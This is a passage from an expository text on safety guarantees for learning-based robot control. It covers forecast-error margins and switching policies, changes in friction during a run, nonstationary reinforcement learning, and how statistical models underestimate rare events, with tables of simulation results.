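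A miss is a forecast error larger than the margin, not a collision. The robot can collide without a miss if the margin correctly allowed for contact but no action could prevent it. Huang and colleagues also assume that the policy is "eventually safe", meaning that the miss rate falls below its target if the margin stays large for long enough. Slowing down might achieve this by making the surroundings easier to predict, but this assumption also concerns only prediction errors. To guarantee safety, the robot would need a safe policy that can avoid a collision from every state in which the robot may switch to it.

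Huang and colleagues demonstrated the difference between the two policies on a simulated highway. They trained both at speeds of up to 30 m/s, then tested them with higher limits. The car could not drive slower than 20 m/s, so neither policy could stop it. Each run lasted 40 seconds unless the car collided.

| Speed range | Fast policy, mean duration and speed | Switching policy, mean duration and speed |
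|---|---|---|
| 20–30 m/s | 33.6 s, 29.0 m/s | 38.7 s, 24.2 m/s |
| 20–40 m/s | 19.4 s, 35.1 m/s | 37.8 s, 23.9 m/s |
| 20–50 m/s | 13.3 s, 36.0 m/s | 34.9 s, 25.3 m/s |

Switching helped most outside the training range, but at least 13% of runs still ended in a collision. This follows from the mean run time of 34.9 seconds, since a collision can shorten a run by at most 40 seconds.

Huang and colleagues also trained a single policy that received the margin as an input and could choose its own response. At speeds of up to 50 m/s, its runs lasted only 20.1 seconds on average. They suggest that the policy encountered only small margins in training, so it never learned how to respond to large ones.

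On a real Unitree Go1 quadruped, the method slowed the robot when it predicted that the camera system would lose track of the robot's position. The robot ran each of three routes three times, with speed settings both inside and outside the range used to train the predictor. It generally followed the routes more accurately with the margin than without it, but usually took slightly longer. The method needs prompt feedback on whether each forecast was correct, which is available for position tracking but not for an obstacle that the robot never detects.

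### Changes during a run

Estimating the current configuration isn't enough if it can change before the robot has time to react. Suppose the braking robot is driving at 5.6 m/s on a floor with μ = 0.8, where it can stop within 2 m. If it reaches a wet patch with μ = 0.2 just as it needs to brake, it will need 8 m to stop. Detecting the change immediately would not help, because the robot is already going too fast.

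The safe speed therefore depends on how much friction can change before the robot stops. If μ can fall to 0.2 at any time, the limit is 2.8 m/s on every floor. If it can fall by at most 0.2, the robot can drive at up to 4.9 m/s where μ is 0.8. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models this problem using a hidden context that can change at every step, and notes that violations may occur when the environment changes faster than the robot can adapt.

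Other recent work on changing environments often studies changes between episodes. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) keeps the dynamics fixed within each episode to simplify the notation. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) also assumes that the context is constant within each episode. This context may include traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness, and sensor noise. The method infers the context from the start of an episode and forecasts how it will change in later ones. It then rejects driving plans with too little predicted clearance and takes a cautious action, such as braking, if no plan passes.

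In a simulated merging task, Tomashevskiy varied how often the context changed between episodes and trained two standard learning algorithms with three random seeds each. Averaged over all settings, the collision rate was 11.8% without the safety layer and 0.3% with it. When the context had a 30% chance of changing after each episode, a fixed safety constraint reduced the collision rate from 17.5% to 6.7%, and the full method reduced it to 0.2%. These results support adapting constraints to the context, but the experiments didn't include a change in the middle of a manoeuvre.

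Whole-run tests can cover such changes if φ includes the floor's history, but the changes must then be as frequent in testing as in deployment. If 2% of deployment runs cross a wet patch and no test run does, τ is at least 2%, even if many test floors were wet throughout.

### When a model misstates rare events

A probability can be wrong even without a distribution shift if engineers calculate it from a model that fits ordinary data well but rare events badly. Suppose a model predicts where another car will be in two seconds. Its error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m for 99.9% of drivers and 5 m for the other 0.1%. Engineers fit a single normal distribution with the correct overall variance.

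| Size of error | Probability under fitted model | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 fitted standard deviations | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| More than 5 fitted standard deviations | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 3,200 |

The model is accurate for common errors, but it underestimates the probability of a very large error by a factor of more than 500. A robot that used it to choose a safe distance would take far more risk than its designers intended.

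Cheng (2021), in *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems*, used recordings of highway traffic to compare several models of car movement, including normal distributions, mixtures of normal distributions, and bounds based on quantiles. He showed that widely used models can be highly inaccurate for rare events. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (2021) concludes that current models of human behaviour cannot support guarantees at risk levels such as 1 in 100 million, even under generous assumptions.

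Counting failures avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution, but confirming a risk of 1 in 100 million at 95% confidence would take about 300 million independent runs without a failure. Redundancy could reduce the amount of testing. If two independent systems each miss a hazard once in 10,000 cases, both miss it once in 100 million. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* considers independence a reasonable assumption for sensor errors but not for predictions of human behaviour. If a pedestrian does something neither system predicts, both may fail together, and the combined risk could be as high as 1 in 10,000.

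Cheng proposes adding rules about how people behave instead of treating their actions as purely random. For example, a driver's signal creates an obligation to act within certain limits, and Cheng learns those limits from data. The robot can then rule out many dangerous possibilities without estimating a tiny probability for each. But the guarantee holds only while people meet their obligations, so engineers still need to know how often people break them.
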